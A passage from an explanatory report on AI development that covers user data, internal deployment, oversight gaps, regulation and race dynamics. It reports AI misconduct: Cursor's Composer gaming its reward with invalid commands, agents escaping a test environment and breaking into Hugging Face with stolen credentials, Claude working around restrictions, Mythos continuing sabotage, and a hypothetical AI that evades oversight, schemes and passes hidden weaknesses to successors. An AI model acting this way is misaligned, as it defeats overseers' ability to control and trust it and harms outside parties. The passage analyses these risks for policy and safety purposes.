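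American officials also want to stop Chinese developers from distilling American models. People disagree about how much this would slow the Chinese companies. One US official told Reuters in November 2026 that the US government saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. A laboratory that sold nothing would give its rivals no answers to copy, which is one of the few ways staying out of the market directly helps a developer keep a lead.

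### Learning from the Tab key

If a developer has no product, its patron cannot buy it a continuous record of people using one. Programming tools provide the clearest measurements of how useful such a record is, because a programmer's next few keystrokes show whether a suggestion was good.

The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that predicts what a programmer will do next. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a prediction or carries on typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trains the model on these responses, from more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their method, the model scores 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when a user rejects one, and zero when it offers nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, making it earns on average

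0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gets the best score by making only those suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of success.

After this training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. For the same number of requests, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer bad ones. This made the tool much less irritating, but it is weaker evidence that the model had become better at programming.

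Old data would not have worked as well, because the training method needs users' responses to what the current model does, and each update makes the earlier responses out of date. Cursor therefore releases a new version and collects fresh responses every one and a half to two hours. A closed laboratory could buy an archive of programming sessions, but it couldn't repeat this process without users.

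Cursor later trained Composer, an agent that takes on larger programming jobs, in a similar way, with modest gains. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in a trial on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Most of Composer's training had already taken place in simulated environments, which work well for programming because engineers can simulate a computer almost perfectly. Cursor turned to real users because the person using the computer is much harder to simulate.

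Learning from real users also caused problems, and some of what Cursor learned was how to fix them. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the scoring.

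Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, reported a larger gain from training a code-completion model on the work of developers inside a company, Tencent Cloud. The share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The system recorded the code before and after the programmer's cursor, waited until the programmer had moved on, and treated whatever code was then in between as the correct completion. Another model trimmed this to a sensible length. The training data therefore came from code written by people responsible for making it work, rather than from ratings.

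Dong and colleagues' results kept improving as they added data, and the improvement carried over to users outside Tencent. So a developer can learn something useful about customers from its own staff, but it needs a lot of staff to do so. If each of SSI's 50 or so employees triggered 2,000 suggestions a day, the company would need 11 years to collect as many as Cursor handles in one day.

Users may matter most to a company that lacks a leading model of its own. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights Moonshot had published, and Composer rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor has not shown how much of Composer's performance came from its users' data and how much from Moonshot's model or Cursor's own simulated training.

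These results don't establish what share of its yearly progress a developer would lose by having no users, which is the figure that matters most for the race. They measure one product at one time, and all of them come from programming, where a laboratory without users would still have good automatic checks.

### The laboratory as its own customer

The largest AI companies are now among the heaviest users of their own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation got 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents worked fewer total hours than the staff. Several teams had held regular sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped because so few people still came.

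In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed up with newer measurements. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A laboratory without customers needs less of that kind of code, although it still has to run its models to train and study them.

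Hours of machine effort are a poor measure of progress. In OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expected computing power and the work that agents can't do to become the bottlenecks. Even if agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go less than twice as fast.

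Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI has sped up its work. In October 2026 it said it had found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. Something may have changed in those weeks, but it is just as likely that the accounts differ because the first relied on an index of measured ability and the second on a research leader's impression. The index deserves more weight.

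According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use this kind of automation to "close the loop", so that its models improve their successors. He says the company warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Companies are supposed to list everything that could go wrong in a prospectus, so the warning may be stronger than Anthropic's actual view. Still, Anthropic apparently doesn't expect its customers to keep it ahead, even with tens of billions of dollars in sales.

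Mathematics provides the best evidence that a model can reach the frontier of a subject before it has any customers. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, and OpenAI has since announced further results in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. In December an unreleased Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The developers could have mathematicians or proof-checking software check the arguments, so they did not need customers' feedback to learn whether the arguments were right.

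These companies were not isolated from the market. Their customers had helped pay for the machines, and OpenAI's researchers use versions of a programming agent that the company also sells. A closed laboratory could rent the same kind of agent from a competitor, but it would get only the models that the competitor was willing to release.

### The Goodhart Singularity

Mathematics and programming may be special cases. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research inside a data centre will not quickly produce a system that is superhuman at everything, because nobody can get good at solving problems without a supply of them. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people target it. Reed thinks an isolated AI that improved itself against tests would keep getting better at the tests, but not necessarily at anything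 else.

Reed argues that a model trained on billions of lines of code from the internet has seen programmers' work itself, because a computer program is text. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions, commentary and advice. Learning to run a company from such material is like learning chess from the commentary without ever seeing the moves. As a small example from board games, he says that Claude can write convincingly about strategy in Dominion but doesn't play it especially well.

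Reed responds to several objections from people who expect a rapid takeoff. He argues that even an algorithm that learns more from each example still needs examples. If the laboratory simulated the missing experience, its researchers, human or artificial, would struggle to tell whether the simulation was teaching the right thing. Even in programming, he notes, the people who maintain real projects would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used test.

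He also has a deeper objection to simulation, borrowed from the economist Friedrich Hayek. What people will pay for, put up with or vote for depends on preferences that they reveal only when they have to choose. Until a product reaches them, that information doesn't exist, so even a very clever computer couldn't deduce it.

Reed doubts the reply that an isolated system could learn how to learn, then pick up everything else within days of its release, because developing that ability would probably require testing it on a wide range of real problems. Humans learn quickly in unfamiliar places, but that ability evolved in response to many kinds of problems.

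Cursor's experience supports part of this. Its engineers had an unusually easy environment to simulate but still found the human user hard to copy. Yet they got only a small improvement from real users, which counts against the view that simulation is close to worthless. The mathematical results don't settle the matter, because the work in mathematics, as in programming, consists of text. Reed warned that he was making bombastic claims, often flippantly, and he called his view of what data the companies hold partly a guess.

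His most convincing point is that even a system that can practise with thousands of copies at once has to learn some lessons in sequence, because each attempt depends on how the last one turned out. If a skill takes 100 successive rounds of trial and correction, learning it would take just over eight days with Cursor's two-hour cycle, but 25 years if each round had to wait for a company's quarterly results. More chips would not shorten that wait, and an isolated developer would not have begun the first round.

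Under Reed's argument, a closed project could still win. It could lead in programming, mathematics and AI research, the skills it needs to build its next model, and enter the market later with a stronger system than anyone else's. Reed also allows that a developer could recreate parts of the economy for itself, for example by buying a law firm or a factory and letting its AI work there. This would give the AI real problems to work on without the developer releasing a product that rivals could copy. It would also be slow and very expensive, and the project would then be isolated only in a loose sense.

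### What users would still have to supply

A patron can replace sales revenue if it is able and willing to keep paying as costs rise severalfold each year. Matching the research part of Anthropic's computing budget in late 2026 would take $20 billion to $24 billion a year, assuming the company still divided its computing between research and customers as it had earlier. Few such patrons exist, and some, like Google, already have their own AI laboratories.

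Automated research and a large staff can replace much of the customer feedback on work that a computer can check, and Tencent's results suggest that staff can also stand in for customers who do similar jobs. They are poor substitutes when success depends on what people outside the company want, or when results take months to appear. For example, a teacher who uses an AI with a class for a year learns things about it that no employee of an AI company could notice.

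How much staying out of the market slows a developer depends on what it is trying to build. A developer building a machine that does AI research may lose little except revenue by going years without customers. But one that aims to build a system that can do nearly any job, as SSI does, will eventually need experience with customers, which its rivals are already gaining.

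## Whether systems kept inside laboratories escape outside scrutiny

A company can sell one model and keep a stronger one for its own staff, who use it to write software, run experiments and build the next model. The public can't use the stronger model or complain about it, but it affects them because it helps determine what the company releases next and how soon.

When a company releases a model, outsiders learn a lot about it regardless of what the company discloses. Users complain, researchers run tests and rivals compare it with their own models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal use produces no such signals.

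Failures inside a laboratory occasionally affect outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for information for a task, Chan reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

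### Why a company might hide its best model

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that AI companies may come to keep their most advanced models to themselves. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They thought a company that could expand from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions might gain far more from doing so than from selling access to the model. Releasing the model would also help rivals, which matters if the first company to build AGI takes most of the market.

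Some delay before release was already normal. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. But companies still sell their strong models, probably because, as of 2026, sales pay for much of the computing power that research needs. A company therefore has better reason to delay a release than to cancel it.

Stix and colleagues also expected models used in-house to have fewer safeguards. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals hinder research. An internal model might have permissions that no customer's copy has, such as starting training runs or changing the software that monitors it. They called this speculative, since companies had published little about internal use.

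Companies take some precautions, such as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's pause of its long-running model, but outsiders know about these two only because the companies disclosed them.

### What could go wrong unseen

One danger is that AI research speeds up and nobody outside notices. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that a developer can match last year's result with a third of the computing power. If E₀ is the efficiency at the start and k is the yearly multiplier, the efficiency after t years is

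E(t) = E₀ × k^t

They suppose that an in-house AI raises k from 3 to 9, so the company makes a normal year's progress in six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. If the speed tripled, k would be 27 and a normal year's progress would take four months.

The numbers are hypothetical, and AI companies still disagree about how much AI speeds up their research. If the best public model were six months behind the one in the laboratory, the company's algorithms would be about 1.7 times as efficient as the public model's at the normal pace, and three times as efficient at the faster pace. A government that judged AI by the models it could buy would miss this lead.

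One model's faults could also pass to the next. Stix and colleagues imagine an AI with the broad task of improving AI research. It cuts the cost of training, so its developers give it more freedom. When ethics reviews and arguments among staff slow it down, it quietly works around them. The work goes well, which reinforces this behavior, and the AI starts to evade oversight routinely. If it also prepares the training of its successor, it could pass the behavior on. A scheming AI, meaning one that secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could sabotage safety research or plant hidden weaknesses in later models.

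The early part of this story has since happened in milder forms. Claude has worked around restrictions during internal use. There is no public evidence that the later part has happened, although Mythos Preview sometimes continued sabotage that testers had begun. Faster research would make such faults harder to catch, because developers would have less time to examine each model before using it to build the next one.

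The last danger is that an executive and a few trusted researchers could use a very capable secret model for their own ends, perhaps even to seize political power. A traditional coup needs many people, any of whom might refuse to take part or reveal the plan, but an AI workforce could replace most of them. If the gains in capability came from better software, the company would also not need to build conspicuous new data centres. Secrecy is thus a further problem on top of the control by a few that worries Tsegaye.

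A coup would require far greater abilities than anyone has demonstrated, but a single line of text can bias a model. Stix and colleagues mention reports that xAI's Grok 3 once had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Outsiders could discuss the instruction because Grok was a public product, but they would not have that opportunity with a model that only its owners used.

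### Five remedies from Apollo

Stix and colleagues proposed several layers of protection, hoping that one would catch what another missed. Some layers depend more than others on the company's good faith.

One proposal is for companies to extend their safety policies to internal use and test a model for scheming before staff start using it. Outside experts could help on site under confidentiality agreements. After a worrying result, a company might limit how much critical code the model may write, or not use it at all. A scheming model might recognise these tests, which would make them less reliable.

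Companies would also write rules on who may use each model and for what purpose. Security researchers with clearance might have full access, while a sales team might have little or none. The rules would also cover AI systems, since a model's main user may soon be another model.

A board would have the final say on internal deployment and could review usage every day. A technical team would enforce the board's decisions, using software that could lock out anyone who broke the rules. A board of employees would answer to the executives it may need to stop. Stix and colleagues allow for an external board or a team in a government agency, either of which would be a better check on a power grab.

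The fourth remedy is for the company to give government agencies a document describing the model's abilities, test results and safeguards before internal use begins. In return, the government might help with energy supplies or physical security. Finally, companies and governments would plan together for emergencies that the other measures fail to prevent.

Stix and colleagues addressed these proposals to companies, which could decline them, and a company that was hiding something would have the most reason to decline.

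### What secrecy protects

There are also good reasons to keep outsiders away. A model that can do AI research is a valuable target for spies, and a thief could run a stolen copy without its safeguards. Kwon and Casper say such a model needs protections that include machines with no internet connection, strict access limits, and monitoring of insiders. These measures isolate the model, and every inspector is one more person who could leak something. Publishing detailed test results could also teach an attacker how to misuse a model.

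Publicity can also spur rivals. The graph OpenAI published for o1 made similar systems easier to reproduce, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that keeping quiet about the best models might slow the race. A rule requiring companies to publish everything could therefore improve outside scrutiny but also help rivals copy systems and speed up the race.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose reducing this conflict by letting a few independent auditors see companies' secrets and publishing only the auditors' conclusions, much as in financial auditing. They agree that companies should keep many details confidential, and add that the public would need experts to interpret those details anyway. But they don't think outsiders should trust companies to assess themselves.

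The auditors would interview staff and examine training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, and the model's internals. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors could work on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI could summarise documents that outsiders may not read. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The audit would cover models in internal use because, as Brundage and colleagues note, a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it.

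Letting auditors examine a model without taking a copy away answers most of the security objection. It does less about trust, because outsiders must then trust the auditor instead of the company. An auditor who depends on the company for fees may judge it leniently, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry.

Auditing also has technical limits. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, the first of which describes the best current practice. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth was feasible in January 2026.

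### What outsiders could see in 2026

The law already gives regulators some information about how developers use AI internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical rules on internal use, and by October 2026 Illinois had also passed a law on transparency and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report. In Europe, the AI Act works together with a code of practice that developers can sign. The table summarizes Kwon and Casper's January 2026 analysis.

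| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular information about internal use | Confidential summaries of risk every quarter | The same, and developers must register every two years | A general description of the developer's safety process |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report at any stage of the model's life |
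| Main gaps | No definition of "extensive" internal use; no way to check the summaries | The same, and the law covers only models with a link to New York | Detailed reports on a model are due only when it reaches the market |

The EU AI Act is hard to apply to internal models. Kwon and Casper think it probably covers most general-purpose models that a company uses seriously in-house, because connecting a model to other tools can count as putting it on the market, but nobody has tested that reading.

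Quarterly summaries may also be too infrequent. At the faster pace in Stix and colleagues' example, algorithms would become about 73% more efficient between summaries, compared with 32% at the normal pace. A company that trains its internal model a little every day can treat each change as too small to report.

SB 53 also has a gap for projects without customers, because it requires the quarterly summaries only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliates. A laboratory like SSI, which sells nothing, would not have to send them, however capable its model. It would still have to report serious incidents if it had trained a model large enough for the law to cover.

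Beyond what these duties require, outsiders depend on developers to let them examine their systems. The UK AI Security Institute and METR both tested GPT-5.6, but they learn little about models that aren't about to be sold by testing one that is. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought METR in to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. METR's access was unusually good for an internal failure, but OpenAI chose to grant it. Access to a model also doesn't guarantee access to its training history, as Järviniemi and colleagues found with Mythos 5.

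#### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An investigator also needs employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to Chan, the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

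The researchers disagree. Korbak said the company cited how he communicated with METR as the reason, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had helped write *AI Behind Closed Doors*, was working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

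Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI may have been enforcing a reasonable rule, but its remaining staff still have reason to be careful with an investigator. The researchers fear that the company's messages about the case have already discouraged open disagreement. SB 53 protects some safety staff who report dangers, but it is less clear whether it would protect those who talk to a private organisation such as METR.

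#### Government evaluators in the building

The SAFE AI Act would replace invitations with a legal right of entry. Its sponsors, two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November. Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

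The draft that followed would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Two rival bills would leave the testing to independent organisations. Similarly, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators may have the power to demand information about a model but can't ask about one they don't know exists. Evaluators based inside the laboratory would help, because they could notice such a model and staff would have an official they were supposed to talk to.

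Testing a model before internal deployment is difficult because, unlike a public release, internal deployment may have no clear start date. Researchers may try a model on small experiments and gradually come to rely on it. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could begin when a model does important work or gains access to sensitive systems, whatever the company calls this. Evaluators who stayed all year could watch for that change, but the law would still have to define it.

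Most of the bill's measures would also take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary could halt dangerous models almost immediately. In that time, algorithms would become about five times as efficient at the normal pace, or 27 times as efficient at the faster one. The bill would give the government a close view of systems that the public couldn't see, which would not reassure Tsegaye.

### Can inspectors do the public's job?

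Other industries rely on inspection well before the public is at risk. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing on people. But AI models change much faster than reactors, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want automatic monitoring between audits and a new review after any major change.

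Even very good inspectors would miss some things that ordinary users find, and the reverse is also true.

| What someone needs to know | Inspectors with deep access | Wide public use |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company has a stronger model in-house | Can find out from computing records and staff | Does not reveal it |
| How a model behaves without safeguards | Can test it directly | Reveals it only after a jailbreak |
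| Whether training rewarded bad conduct | Can examine the training records | Reveals only the results |
| Whether insiders gave a model hidden instructions | Can find them if the logs are complete | Sometimes reveals them in a public model |
| Which rare faults appear in ordinary jobs | Can find a few | Reveals many, if users notice and report them |
| What happens to people who rely on a model for months | Can only guess | Reveals it, if someone studies them |
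| How schools, courts and employers adapt | Cannot find out in advance | Reveals it gradually |

Inspection can mostly substitute for public use when a model stays inside the laboratory, because the faults in the last three rows mainly do harm after public release. Internal use can also supply some of the missing experience, since a company may run its agents for millions of hours. The main exception is a subtle fault that passes to a later model. For example, if an internal model writes training material that rewards flattery, neither staff nor inspectors may notice until the public is using the later model.

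At release, inspection stops being enough. Even with excellent inspectors, a developer on a straight shot would need a gradual release as well.

Users of Claude Fable 5 had little chance of seeing the misconduct of Mythos 5, a related model. Companies with many customers therefore need inspectors for their internal models almost as much as SSI does.

After outsiders find a fault, the developer still has to correct it. OpenAI, which had customers to lose, withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days of the public's reaction. An auditor who can only publish a summary has less influence than customers do, particularly over a company with nothing on sale. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would have more influence than such an auditor, because the government could block a model that failed its standards.

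## How competition decides which approach prevails

A company that delays a model to fix a fault risks more when a rival is ready to take its customers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, during which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts rated competition between AI developers or states as severe a risk as AI's dangerous capabilities. They gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual.

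The bar for a catastrophe was fairly low, since a loss of just over $100 billion would count, and the percentages are the experts' opinions rather than measured frequencies. Even with practical precautions in place, the experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Competition was not one of the five, apparently because they thought people could reduce that risk.

### A race in which caution costs points

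Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed how competition could lead careful people to take risks that none of them wanted. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score builds the AI. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

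Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A is ahead of team B by 0.2, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. A would like to be completely safe, but it has to consider what B will do. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, B could win the race by choosing slightly less than 0.4. B would do so, because almost a 40% chance of its own success, worth 1, is better for it than a 60% chance of A's success, worth 0.5.

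A therefore has to lower its own safety until B no longer gains by overtaking it. This happens at 0.4, where B gets 0.2 whether it wins with a safety level of 0.2 or lets A win. In general, if the leader is ahead by Δ, its safety level is

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. A wins the race, with a 60% chance of disaster. If its lead had been 0.5, it could have been completely safe. If its lead had stayed at 0.2 but enmity had been 1, the chance of disaster would have been 80%.

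Armstrong and colleagues then draw each team's capability at random, with every value from 0 to a maximum, μ, equally likely. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more than cutting corners. The table shows the average chance of disaster their formulas give when μ is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
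|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. For example, when the importance of capability (μ) is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. This is because only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

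Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that AI development is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Knowing gives a weak team a reason to gamble and a leader with a close rival a reason to hurry. Whether it is better for teams to know about their rivals or only about themselves depends on the enmity between them and on how much capability matters. This is relevant to whether AI companies should publish their progress, as OpenAI and Anthropic have recently begun to do.

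### When contact also makes a system safer

The model seems to describe isolation well if s stands for how isolated a project is. Isolation then slows a project, as the economic critics say, and makes disaster less likely, as its defenders say. Competition would push developers to give up isolation, which would leave everyone in more danger. A developer could stay isolated only if it had a large lead, if its rivals were friendly, or if a ban like the one behind the Multinational AGI Consortium removed those rivals.

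This conclusion fails if contact with users makes a system safer as well as faster to develop. Let k be a project's contact with society, from 0 to 1, and let its score be c + k. If its chance of avoiding disaster is also k, every team will choose full contact, which improves both its score and everyone's safety, even though the teams are as competitive as before.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. As an invented example, suppose the chance of avoiding disaster is

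1 − (k − 0.6)²

A completely isolated project then has a 36% chance of disaster, a project with contact of 0.6 has none, and a completely open one has a 16% chance. Two equally capable teams would both open up completely, since either would lose by holding back. A team with a lead of 0.2 could stop at 0.8, because its rival couldn't pass it even with full contact, and the risk would be only 4%. Competition pushes the teams past the safest point here, but still leaves them much safer than isolation would.

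How much contact with the economy and society helps depends on the danger. In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that society has to deal with each level of AI capability in turn and that this "cannot be done in a vacuum". That is a good reason to expect contact to help society prepare, but a weaker reason to expect it to help with a system that hides its goals. Altman, whose company makes its money from deployment, did not present contact as a complete safety strategy. He expected periods when developers would have to solve serious safety problems before going further.

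Many precautions also take time whether or not a project is isolated. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can still skip a month of testing, and OpenAI released its sycophantic update in 2025 without testing it for sycophancy. The original model applies to those precautions even if isolation is useless. It also applies to iterative deployment, because developers can learn from one model only if they wait to see what went wrong before they build the next, and a race shortens that wait.

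### Two chatbots that stayed inside

In 2022 two companies held back chatbots that they could have released, and a competitor got there first.

Google announced LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in May 2021. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted the public to use it. Google's executives refused, saying it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, and the two left to found Character.AI, a chatbot company. In August 2022 Google began letting small groups try LaMDA in a few restricted demonstrations.

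OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By one estimate, it had 100 million monthly users about two months later. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December that a mistake would do more damage to Google's reputation than to a small company's. But Google was already changing course, and in February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA. An advertisement showed Bard making a factual mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to the public in March.

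By waiting, Google avoided blame for releasing an unreliable chatbot, at least for a while. But it lost the chance to be first, and two of the people who understood LaMDA best left. In 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring both of them back. Google also lost much of the benefit of its caution by launching Bard in a hurry.

Google had commercial as well as safety reasons for holding back LaMDA. It had a reputation to protect, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have damaged its search advertising business. A company can hold back a product for commercial reasons and describe this as responsibility, so LaMDA is only a rough test of what happens to careful developers.

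Anthropic's case is closer to a real test. It trained the first version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because the company worried that a release would speed up the race. It opened Claude to customers in March 2023, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. It had explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models was now smaller.

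Anthropic gained some months to study the model without customers. It could afford to wait because it had raised $580 million in April 2022. But it lost the chance to make Claude the best-known chatbot, and ChatGPT has had far more ordinary users ever since. If Anthropic's restraint delayed the race, the delay lasted only until OpenAI released something similar.

The race model helps explain why Google changed so quickly. Before ChatGPT, Google knew roughly how capable its own system was but had less reason to think that a rival was close, or that the public wanted a chatbot that sometimes made things up. Google learned both from ChatGPT's release. It no longer had a comfortable lead over its rivals, and it became less cautious, as the formula predicts.

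At the end of 2026, Google and Anthropic were both making some of the strongest public models, and Anthropic's reported sales were larger than OpenAI's, so neither case shows that careful developers must lose. But both companies recovered by going to market, so their recoveries aren't evidence that isolation can win. Their delays were also short, and both had other sources of money, which a smaller company might not have had. They are famous partly because they survived, and a careful laboratory that ran out of money in 2022 would be less likely to be remembered as an example.

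OpenAI won by releasing a weaker model early while still holding back GPT-4. This was closer to iterative deployment than to recklessness.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues treat competition as one of the obstacles to managing AI's risks, since time spent on testing and safeguards gives rivals a chance to release first. They found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly as voluntary commitments. A company can weaken such a commitment when a rival gets close, which is when the race model predicts it will want to.

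### Does sharing tighten the race?

If a leader's safety depends on its lead, anything that helps rivals catch up makes the race more dangerous. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) applied this to publishing research and code. He argued that when everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them can get close to the frontier.

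In a close race, the leader might be unable to pause for safety work without losing its lead. Bostrom imagined a safety measure that took six months to design and test, and that developers could start on only once the rest of the system was working. A developer with a year's lead could do this work and still be first, but one with a month's lead would lose its position to someone less careful if it paused. A close race would also rule out safety measures that made a system perform worse. If a safe AI ran a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead could use it without falling behind.

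A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include someone willing to go ahead without safeguards. If each developer independently had a 10% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 27% with three developers and 65% with ten. So even if publishing research made each developer slightly more careful, it could increase the danger by bringing in more developers.

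This argument supports keeping knowledge private, but not keeping outsiders away. Bostrom thought outside researchers might help with safety more than with capability. Developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, because they get more objective feedback on whether it works. Outsiders who don't share the developers' optimism could correct this. They might also care more about safety, which benefits everyone, than about a particular company's product.

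He therefore favoured partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and oversee its plans but do not necessarily get its code. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else. Being open about goals could also help, and would lower e in the race model, because rivals who expect to benefit from someone else's success have less reason to rush.

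Owning shares in one another's companies could do the same. Alphabet owns part of Safe Superintelligence (SSI), so it would gain something if SSI won. But a small stake changes little for a company whose main business is at risk, and close ties between rivals can also help them avoid competing on price.

Bostrom considered a strategy in which a developer starts out open and becomes secretive when the race is nearly over. This would bring the early benefits of openness, since most of what developers published early would have spread by then anyway. But a promise to share AI's benefits means little if the company can change its mind. Secrecy also makes it harder to recruit researchers. Bostrom observed that many prefer to work where they can publish, because it builds their reputations. A secretive laboratory has to offer them something else, such as more money or a mission they believe in.

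Some evidence since 2017 complicates his argument. Leading American companies became much more secretive about their methods, yet in 2026 they led one another by only months. Staff changed employers, customers could study the products, and several companies could buy huge amounts of computing power. Secrecy may have kept the leads from being even shorter, but it did not give any developer a lead long enough to spend a year on safety.

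### What it cost OpenAI to slow down

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI tested whether a leading developer could slow down by itself. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early signs that its upcoming Astra model might have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work.

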